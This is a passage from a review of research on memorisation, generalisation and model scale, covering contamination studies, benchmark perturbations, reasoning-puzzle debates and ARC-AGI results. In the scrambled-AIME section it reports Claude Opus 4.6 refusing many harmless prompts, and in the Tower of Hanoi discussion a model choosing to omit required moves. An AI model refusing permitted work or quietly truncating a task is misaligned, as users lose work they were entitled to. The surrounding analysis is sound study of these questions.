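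A model may not need to fill its memory before it learns a general rule. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division with numbers that wrap around at a prime. With the prime 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which wraps around to 3. Some models learned the rule straight away, although they had more than enough capacity to memorise all the training answers. Larger models memorised the answers first and learned the rule later. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising, where memorising speeds up more as models grow. More data slow memorising down, and with the largest primes they tried, 197 and 199, no model size consistently memorised first.

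Larger models memorise faster, even when the data has no pattern to learn. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random strings of 100 zeros and ones. When they replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. Their largest one-layer model learned some of the new strings after seeing them once. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), larger Pythia models also memorised faster, but early in additional training they were slower to extend a new property to related things, as a person might extend a fact about robins to sparrows. So when the amount of data is fixed, increasing a model's size may improve memorisation before it improves generalisation.

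### Common and rare terms

Early attempts to connect answers with training data counted how often particular words or numbers appeared in it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The model was over 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less common in the Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, its multiplication accuracy was 78 points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the rarest tenth, and the difference for addition was 17 points. For converting decades into years, which only requires adding a zero, the difference disappeared with eight examples.

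Smaller models had smaller gaps, but only because they failed on nearly everything except the most common numbers. Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency caused the differences. Common numbers such as 20 and 50 are also easy to multiply by.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in 34 models that match pictures with text or generate pictures. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of fish or flower, appeared in five training collections. Each tenfold increase in examples went with roughly the same gain in performance. If the gain were 10 points, for instance, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% would take 1,000 times as many examples. The pattern remained when they took a collection of 200 million training samples and removed the 50 million most similar to the tests. However, recognising a rare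 fish is a matter of knowledge, so the result can't be applied directly to reasoning.

Later work has looked at how familiar a whole problem is. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) grades chess positions by how close they are to likely training data. Newer models improved less on positions that were less familiar. Extra reasoning before each move cut the average loss from bad moves by 77% on familiar positions and 65% on the least familiar ones. With little reasoning, the average loss was about 16 times as large on the least familiar positions as on familiar ones, so the extra reasoning would raise that ratio to about 25. As in several of the training experiments, performance improved everywhere while the relative gap widened.

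### Factual recall and reasoning

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, developed a method that looks for links between a question and its answer. It has three steps:

1. Find pairs of phrases, one from the question and one from the correct answer, that are close in meaning. In a translation task, these might be "red house" and "maison rouge".
2. Count how often the two appear in the same document of the pretraining data, and divide by how often the question phrase appears. If "red house" appears 1,000 times and the two phrases share 50 documents, the result is 5%.
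3. Rank all the pairs by this figure and by the probability that the model gives to the answer phrase, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A high correlation means the model's probabilities follow the phrase statistics of its training data. Wang and colleagues call this distributional memorisation. It doesn't require the model to repeat any document word for word.

They applied the method to Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters. Scores on all four tasks tended to rise with model size, but the correlation between scores and phrase statistics strengthened only on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where it was above 0.35. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the correlation decreased with size and was generally weaker for questions that need reasoning than for those that need knowledge. It was not significant for translation or for the school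 word problems in GSM8K. In translation, larger models produced more phrase pairs that appear nowhere in the pretraining data.

The result for mathematics is weaker than it looks, because the measure can't separate sound reasoning from noise. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, but a model whose probabilities were random would also have a low correlation, and the Pythia models solved under 5% of the GSM8K problems. The MMLU results need the same caution, because Wang and colleagues think the weakness of the Pythia models also explains their noisy scores there.

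Even for factual questions, short phrases explain only part of the improvement. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked Pythia models through pretraining using a related measure that relies mostly on the last few tokens before each prediction. The match with the training data peaked and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising. Li and colleagues attribute the later gains to connections across longer stretches of text. But a model can still memorise a connection between a name and a fact several sentences apart, so these gains aren't proof of reasoning.

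*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared material that OLMo 2 models had trained on with material they had not. The table gives the errors of the smallest and largest models. The factual questions were multiple choice with four options, and the mathematics results are for models after RL.

| Comparison | Parameters | Error on first group | Error on second group | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
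|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web facts in the data / events after training | 7 billion | 29.9% | 67.1% | 37.2 | 2.2 |
| | 32 billion | 19.8% | 56.2% | 36.4 | 2.8 |
| Common names / names that appear once | 7 billion | 13.5% | 46.4% | 32.9 | 3.4 |
| | 32 billion | 7.8% | 31.8% | 24.0 | 4.1 |
| GSM8K training problems / GSM8K test problems | 7 billion | 19.8% | 25.7% | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| | 32 billion | 9.9% | 12.4% | 2.5 | 1.3 |

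Ye and colleagues correctly conclude that scale can't make up for a lack of exposure to a fact. But this is little evidence about reasoning, since nobody can work out who won an election from newspapers printed before it. The gap for recent events also comes partly from the test's design, because Ye and colleagues removed every question that any of their models had answered correctly in an open-ended version.

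In mathematics, having seen a problem in training gave models only a small advantage, and the advantage shrank as the models got larger. At 32 billion parameters, the models did better on unseen GSM8K problems than on some other problems from their training data, presumably because the training problems were harder. These results count against the idea that the models mainly look up stored solutions. But the training and test problems in GSM8K are of the same kind, so a model could solve both with the same narrow set of templates.

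### Documents that show how to solve a problem

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which documents a model's answer depends on. They used influence functions, which estimate from the model's gradients how much more or less probable an answer would become if a document had slightly more weight in training. Measuring a document's effect directly would mean removing it, retraining the model and comparing the results, which takes far too much compute to do for millions of documents.

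Researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models from the company Cohere. The models have 7 and 35 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. Each answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Missing data doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the 5 million documents included a step of the solution, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but in documents that had little influence.

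The influential documents tended to show a procedure. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 documents with the most influence on the larger model included an explanation or code for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers. Individual documents also had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones, especially in the larger model. Code was much more common among the influential documents than in the training data as a whole.

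So the models didn't simply retrieve the answers. They may still have learned a separate procedure for each kind of problem, as the coverage argument would predict. This fits the finding that a training document's influence on one kind of reasoning problem was mostly uncorrelated with its influence on another. Ruis and colleagues chose tasks that the models could already do at least 80% of the time, so their study can show where a familiar skill comes from, but not whether a model can work out how to solve an unfamiliar problem.

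The 5 million documents contained 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rare documents outside the sample could have had far more influence on the reasoning questions. They think this is unlikely, because the influential documents they did find were clearly relevant and the tasks involved only simple arithmetic and algebra.

### Test problems in other words

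Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for matching strings of text, which misses problems that have the same solution but different wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such near-duplicates in all of OLMo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. A program found passages similar to each test item, and a language model then judged whether learning to solve the problem in the passage would be enough to solve the test item.

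They found near-duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming competition problems. Filters taken from published model reports, together with other standard methods, removed only 11% of the CodeForces near-duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the RL data, an error that OLMo's developers have since fixed.

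Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. OLMo 3's accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both the half it had trained on and the half it hadn't. Its accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles didn't improve. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the model gets better at new items from the same benchmark but not at related tests. But this is weak evidence that nothing transferred, because OLMo 3 did little better than guessing on the detective puzzles and a small improvement might not have shown.

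In a more realistic test, four of every 10,000 training examples were near-duplicates of any given MuSR problem, about the rate estimated for MBPP. This raised accuracy on the unused half by 10 to 11 points compared with fine-tuning on clean data, which had itself helped two of the three models. Qwen3-8B gained 7.8 points from clean data and a further 9.9 when near-duplicates replaced some of it. Qwen3.5-9B gained 8.2 points and then a further 11.4. The near-duplicates therefore account for a little over half of each model's total gain.

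These shares don't apply to published benchmark gains in general. OLMo 3's data contained no natural near-duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows what would happen if MuSR were as contaminated as MBPP. The effect also varied. Near-duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The benefit of near-duplicates of MBPP problems carried over to HumanEval, a separate programming test, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%.

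Training on enough other problems can raise a model's test score more than training on the test itself. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics and science benchmarks. The model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples, 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, and 61.2% after training on 1.2 million clean examples. This comparison would be misleading if the largest set also contained near-duplicates of the test items that its filters had missed.

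### Copying, correlation and secret data

A correlation between frequency and accuracy doesn't prove that a model copies. Common kinds of problem come with more varied examples and better explanations, which could also help a model learn a general method. Finding a test item in the training data isn't proof either, because a model can store an item without using it, a distinction *Excess Separability* (2026) draws from earlier work. Adding or removing particular documents and retraining the model would give stronger evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues did this on a small scale with fine-tuning.

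Ye and colleagues searched for exact strings, so they may also have made the opposite mistake of classing a fact as rare when the data contained it many times in other words. The same problem affects any claim that an answer is new because nobody found it in the training data.

Outsiders can't do any of these searches on the training data of the most capable models. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) listed OLMo and Pythia as the only known models with fully open and searchable pretraining data. The largest models in these studies had 35 billion parameters. Frontier models learn from much more data, including text that other models have rewritten or generated, so they may well have seen more near-duplicates. They may also have seen more of the varied examples that helped small models combine skills.

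Researchers also can't easily tell from a model's behaviour what it was trained on. The standard test checks whether the model predicts a passage unusually well. Morris and colleagues found that this test becomes less accurate as the training data grow. They estimate that it does no better than chance on an average passage once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. Another test checks whether a model assigns higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in a shuffled order. It can reveal that the whole file was in the training data, but it can't detect paraphrases or items that appeared separately.

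## Test scores across model sizes

Outsiders can't search the training data of the most capable models, but anyone with access to a model can test it. Researchers usually give many released models the same problems and compare their scores with their parameter counts or estimated training compute. If scale closes the generalisation gap, larger models should lose less accuracy than smaller ones on unfamiliar problems.

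The main weakness of this design is that larger models also differ from smaller ones in their data, post-training and release date, any of which could explain a better score. The effects of these differences can be very large. In their study of pretraining compute and test scores, Zhang and colleagues estimated what the best models with 13 billion parameters could score on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The estimate rose from 3% at the start of their data in 2022 to 94% at the end in 2026.

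A single model's score can also be misleading. One fine-tuned version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next best version scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they note that isolated spikes can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked test items. Comparing different sizes within one family helps, because a developer usually trains them at about the same time and in much the same way.

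### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities, including multi-step reasoning, that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better than chance beyond it, according to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). If abilities appear this way, a model's complete failure on some kind of problem is weak evidence of how a larger model will do.

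Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from the choice of metric. Suppose five models, each ten times the size of the one before, have to work out products with ten digits. Each increase in size halves the error rate per digit, and the error rate is always twice as high on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones. An answer counts as correct only if all ten digits are right. If errors are independent, then

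whole-answer accuracy = (per-digit accuracy)¹⁰

| Model | Per digit, familiar | Per digit, unfamiliar | Gap in points | Whole answer, familiar | Whole answer, unfamiliar | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30 | 3% | 0% | 3 |
| 2 | 85% | 70% | 15 | 20% | 3% | 17 |
| 3 | 92.5% | 85% | 7.5 | 46% | 20% | 26 |
| 4 | 96.25% | 92.5% | 3.75 | 68% | 46% | 22 |
| 5 | 98.1% | 96.25% | 1.9 | 83% | 68% | 15 |

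On unfamiliar problems, the first two models get almost no whole answers right and the third gets a fifth of them right, although accuracy per digit rises with each model. The gap halves from each model to the next when measured per digit, but when measured by whole answers it grows from 3 points to 26 before shrinking. Someone who tested only the first three models by whole answers would therefore conclude that scaling makes the gap worse.

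Scores can jump even when the answer has only one part. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a hidden score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of model size, and a test that records only whether that score has passed a threshold. The same thing happens when a model always gives its most probable answer to a yes-or-no question. As models grow, the probability of the right answer may rise gradually from 45% to 55%, but the recorded result changes from wrong to right.

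The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites several studies that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during a single training run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a finding by Du and colleagues that models start to improve on certain tasks only once their pretraining loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the metric is continuous. This fits Michaud's account, in which networks learn some skills all at once.

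A product with nine of its ten digits correct is useless to someone who needs the answer, so a jump in the share of fully correct answers can matter a great deal in practice. But researchers need a smoother measure, such as the share of correct digits, to find out whether scale is helping at all, particularly while the models still fail nearly every problem.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

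On some tasks, scores fell as models grew. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held in 2022 and 2023, collected 11 of these tasks. In one, the model had to end a famous saying with an unusual word given in the instructions. Larger models had memorised the sayings better and were more likely to complete them in the usual way. However, Wei and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any in the contest. With these models included, scores still fell steadily with scale on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others, scores fell at first and then rose again.

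So a decline in scores over a limited range of model sizes may not continue. It also may not mean that the larger models understand less, since a small model can score well for the wrong reason. A study of vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, gives a clear example.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, tested 112 vision language models on whether a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes. In one video, someone pours all the water from a tall glass into a wide one. In the control, some of the water stays in the first glass. Other videos show rows of coins, straws and lumps of playdough. The test has 192 videos in which the quantity stays the same and 192 controls in which it changes. The model gets 3 to 16 frames and chooses from three answers, one of which is that the quantities are the same.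 People answered 98% of the questions correctly.

Luo and colleagues compared the scores with model size, which ranged from 1 billion to 76 billion parameters. A line fitted to model size accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores for the conserved quantities (R² = 0.019) and 24% for the controls (R² = 0.239).

The figure for the conserved quantities is hard to interpret, because a model can get full marks on them by always answering "the same". Many models strongly favoured this answer and usually gave it even when the researchers replaced the frames with blank white pictures. A better measure is how often a model gets both a video and its matching control right. Random guessing would get about 11% of the pairs right, and always answering "the same" would get none. The table gives the scores for two families of open models.

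| Model | Parameters | Quantity conserved | Quantity changed | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5 (MPO version) | 1 billion | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| | 8 billion | 73.9% | 26.3% | 15.3% |
| | 38 billion | 72.8% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 3 billion | 76.9% | 14.3% | 2.9% |
| | 7 billion | 64.1% | 21.6% | 7.4% |
| | 32 billion | 81.8% | 22.8% | 16.7% |
| | 72 billion | 89.7% | 22.0% | 17.3% |
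| People | | 98.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% |

InternVL's scores on the conserved quantities fall as the model grows, because the smallest model answers "the same" almost every time. The larger models get far more pairs right. Luo and colleagues conclude that scaling shifts the models' bias without enabling them to reason about the change. A shift in bias probably explains part of the pattern, but the share of correct pairs also rises with each increase in model size in both families. The improvement is still small compared with the remaining gap, and in Qwen it had almost stopped by 72 billion parameters.

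Parameter counts are also only a rough measure of scale here. One version of InternVL-3.5 has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. It got 9% of the pairs right, less than the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose size Google hasn't published, had the highest score, 41%.

The failures may come from perception as much as from reasoning. Luo and colleagues examined the internals of one 7-billion-parameter model and found that its typical wrong answers were associated with too much attention to the first frame and too little to the later ones. But giving the models more frames did not reliably help. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

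### Base models and post-trained models

The effect of size also depends on whether researchers test models before or after post-training. Zhang and colleagues combined about 5,000 existing test results with more than 2,000 of their own. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute, C. They used an S-shaped curve:

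score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀ C))

Here y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, y₀ + L is the highest, and a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. At 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.7 times Chinchilla's training compute, the estimate was 54% on both the hardest MATH problems and MuSR, the test of reasoning about stories.

Zhang and colleagues plotted MuSR scores against model size and found that larger models did clearly better after post-training, but had no clear advantage as base models. They suggest that a larger model can have more potential for multi-step reasoning even when its score as a base model is no higher. This would fit the view that pretraining supplies the component skills and later training teaches the model to use them. Another possible explanation is that developers may put more effort into post-training their larger models, and this comparison can't separate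 the two.

In general, base models with more pretraining compute quite often scored lower than those with less, while the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute. An experimenter who tests only base models could therefore miss a benefit of scale that appears after post-training.

Post-training helped more on some benchmarks than on others. With the same compute, base models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below them on MATH. By 2026, the best 13-billion-parameter models could reach an estimated 94% on the hardest MATH problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. MATH has been public since 2021, and developers have trained on many similar problems, so the 94% mostly reflects how well a small model can do a familiar kind of mathematics. The gap between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that reasoning fits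 into a small model and knowledge doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the models of one period, and on four of the six benchmarks, including MuSR, those curves also described the next period's models well. New training methods had therefore done little to raise the best scores at a given level of compute. Mathematics was the main exception and kept improving. Three common factors accounted for about 95% of the variation between models across the six scores, but only one clearly rose with compute. This suggests that scale improves something the benchmarks share, which is more consistent with the compression argument than with a separate gain for each subject. The shared improvement could also simply be fewer careless mistakes.

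### Altered and newly written tests

All six benchmarks consist of fixed, public problems, so a rising score may partly reflect contamination. Researchers can guard against this by altering the problems or writing new ones. Two projects from 2024 did so for GSM8K, the set of school word problems. GSM1k consisted of new problems in the same style. Some models scored noticeably lower on it than on GSM8K, while the strongest models scored about the same on both. GSM-Symbolic turned 100 of the original problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. One version added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't, and accuracy fell by up to 65%.

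*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested newer models on the same 100 problems, altered in several ways. Irrelevant material and very long inputs still caused performance to collapse, but only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models performed well under most changes of wording and format. Optimists about scaling would predict this, but GSM8K and its variants have been public for so long that the altered problems are no longer very unfamiliar.

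In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. They scrambled the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, for example by reversing every word or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt nearly always explained how to undo the change. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 53% for a 7-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Accuracy also fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts.

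These differences partly reflect factors other than mathematical reasoning. Models process text in tokens that often cover several letters, which makes rearranging single characters awkward. Unscrambling also uses up tokens, and Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached the 32,000-token limit. The test doesn't rule out recall either, since a model that has restored the text could then recognize the original problem. The results do show that the best commercial models could follow an unusual instruction and then solve the problem, which the smaller open models often couldn't.

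In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last. Accuracy on that problem fell in every open model they tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, so increasing size within this range didn't remove the weakness.

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) measures more directly how the effect of a disturbance changes with model size, by putting errors into a model's chain of thought and checking whether the model still reaches the right answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, resistance to a wrong calculation rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in parameters, from roughly 0.4 in the smallest models to between 0.8 and 0.9 in those above 500 billion. Resistance to unnecessary steps rose by less than 0.01, because small models already ignored them almost perfectly. Recovering from a wrong calculation matters most on long problems.

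A new edition of a competition is the simplest fresh test, because its problems can't have been in the data of models trained earlier. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models scored lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, although people had done better on the 2025 problems. They thought this might be a sign of contamination in the older set. Zhang and colleagues later checked AIME 2025 itself for contamination. They compared 90 models released before and after the competition, using each model's score on 500 MATH problems to predict its AIME score. The later models did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Modest contamination is still possible, but this result makes it unlikely that recall explains most of the recent progress on these problems.

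### Puzzles of rising difficulty

The AIME comparison was a preliminary to the main part of the study by Shojaee and colleagues, who work at Apple. They wanted problems whose difficulty they could raise step by step without changing the rules, and they chose four puzzles:

- *Tower of Hanoi.* The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
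- *Checker Jumping.* Red and blue pieces in a row have to change places by sliding or jumping. With n pieces of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing.* Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is there too.
- *Blocks World.* The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with versions that don't. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models were ahead on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds of model dropped to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers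 concluded that these models had not learned to solve planning problems in a general way.

Lawsen (2025) soon pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds two people can take at most three pairs across, a boat that holds three can take at most five, and a larger boat can take any number. Shojaee and colleagues' unsolvable puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat that held three. The Decoder reported that when other researchers used only solvable puzzles, models reliably solved even large ones but still had trouble with some of moderate difficulty.

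Lawsen's other main objection is about the length of the answers. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so an answer of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). However, most models failed before reaching nine disks, which take only 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would leave out the remaining moves so the answer wouldn't get too long.

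Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials, and the models may have recalled the solution, which is a standard exercise in programming courses. His test shows that the models knew the method, though they couldn't reliably carry it out step by step in Shojaee and colleagues' test. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article that otherwise sides with Shojaee and colleagues, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

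The sudden collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the metric effect in reverse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. If the error rate per move stays constant, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves the puzzle 90% of the time at one size would solve it about 81% of the time with one more disk, 66% with two more, 43% with three, 19% with four and 3% with five. Its score can therefore fall almost to zero without any change in its reasoning. To handle one more disk equally well, a model has to halve its error rate per move, so even a tenfold reduction adds only about three disks.

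But constant error rates don't explain why, as Lawsen notes, models could write more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi yet fail puzzles with much shorter solutions. He attributes this to how much search each puzzle requires, since the right move in the Tower of Hanoi always follows from a simple rule, while Blocks World offers many possible moves at each step. Familiarity could be another reason, because the Tower of Hanoi is by far the best known of the four puzzles.

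Newer models can solve harder puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles, each with five or more levels of difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable on River Crossing, where the others often failed from the second level onwards. On a logic puzzle, GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to the sixth, while most of the others began to fail at the third. But no model was best at every puzzle. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved the easiest level of Sudoku, and all six models failed the harder levels. Some of these failures may have been formatting errors, since a program checked the answers and rejected any it couldn't read.

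Utsho and colleagues take the abrupt declines as a sign of pattern matching because they assume that a model with a real method would get worse gradually. That assumption conflicts with their own formula, in which the chance of completing a long solution falls steeply even when the error rate per step stays constant. The study also can't show how much model size contributed, because Google and OpenAI haven't published the sizes of the two models that most often did best.

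*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed on Blocks World, one of the puzzles that the earlier models failed. Gemini 3 Pro still performed well when the researchers disguised the problem so that it no longer looked like one about blocks. This is better evidence of a general method than a longer solution to a famous puzzle would be, because a model that relied on the usual wording should have failed the disguised version.

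### Whether the gap closes or moves

Strong models now easily handle altered school mathematics problems, but the same kinds of alteration still lower their scores on longer tasks. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports on ten frontier models working as agents that used software to carry out 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The researchers paired every task with versions that differed from it in one respect. They ran all the models in the same harness, so differences in the surrounding software can't explain the results. All ten models did worse on the altered tasks in both benchmarks, and models with identical scores on the original tasks had very different drops in score. The ranking of the models is unreliable with so few tasks, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten did worse on both benchmarks.

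The gap most plausibly shrinks on any particular kind of problem and reopens on harder ones. This is partly because researchers switch to a harder test, on which models still fail, once every model solves both the original and the altered problems. At that point the old test is no longer useful for comparing models. A gap that seems persistent may therefore be a series of different gaps. The conservation videos are an exception because they are easy for people, yet the largest open models still got most of the pairs wrong.

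It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from training compute, because newer models also have better post-training and write much longer chains of thought, and few of these studies hold either constant. A stronger test would use models of different sizes from one family, all trained on the same data. It would make the same alterations to problems at several levels of difficulty and measure how errors on the original and altered versions each change with model size.

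## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games, 2019 to 2026

Altered versions of old tests soon become familiar to models too. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series to avoid this by giving every problem its own rule, which the solver can't have practised. The series has run since 2019, longer than any other test built to resist memorisation, so it covers most of the period in which developers scaled up language models. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet started with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and has twice added a harder version.

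### The grid puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 gives a few pairs of small grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by some rule, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the example of objects that move as if gravity pulled them. In such a puzzle, the first pair might show two blocks floating above a grey line and then resting on it. In the second pair, the line might run down the right-hand side, and the blocks slide to the right. If the test grid then had the line at the top, a solver who had learned only "move the blocks down" would get it wrong.

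People find most of these puzzles easy. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has rules with more steps, and people need about 300 seconds for an average puzzle instead of 30, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

ARC Prize publishes some of the puzzles and withholds two sets. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which carries a small risk of a leak because the puzzles pass through the companies' servers. It uses the fully private set for a yearly competition in which programs run offline with limited computing power. The hidden puzzles themselves should therefore not appear in training data, but developers can still train on any number of puzzles in the same style.

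### Reasoning and adaptation at test time

Pretraining alone barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, trained with far more compute, scored about 5% in 2024. The best program in the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% without a large neural network. It tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* still described the newest "base LLMs" as poor at these puzzles.

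On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a "base LLM" is a general-purpose model that answers without extended reasoning, whether or not it has had post-training. So the record shows that more pretraining didn't enable models to solve the puzzles without extended reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* explains this with the coverage argument, but there are other possible reasons. A single wrong cell makes the whole output grid wrong, so small errors add up as they do on long problems. A rule with several dependent steps is also hard to carry out in one pass.

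Scores rose quickly once systems could do more computation on each puzzle. In the 2024 competition, programs that briefly trained on a puzzle's examples before answering reached 53.5% on the private set. That December, OpenAI's o3, which writes a long chain of thought, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute per puzzle. ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that readers would have to revise all their intuitions about what AI could do.

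Pretraining may still have contributed to these jumps by supplying skills that models could apply only when allowed to reason at length, as the studies of post-trained models also suggest. The gains made by o3 depended on RL as well as test-time compute, because RL had taught it to use its long chains of thought.

ARC-AGI-2 followed a similar course. The winner of the 2025 competition, Nvidia's NVARC team, reached 24% with a 4-billion-parameter model, using generated puzzles and training on each puzzle at test time. In December 2025, the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles by running GPT-5.2 inside its own software, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 90.4% of the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% of those in ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude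 Opus 5* (2026).

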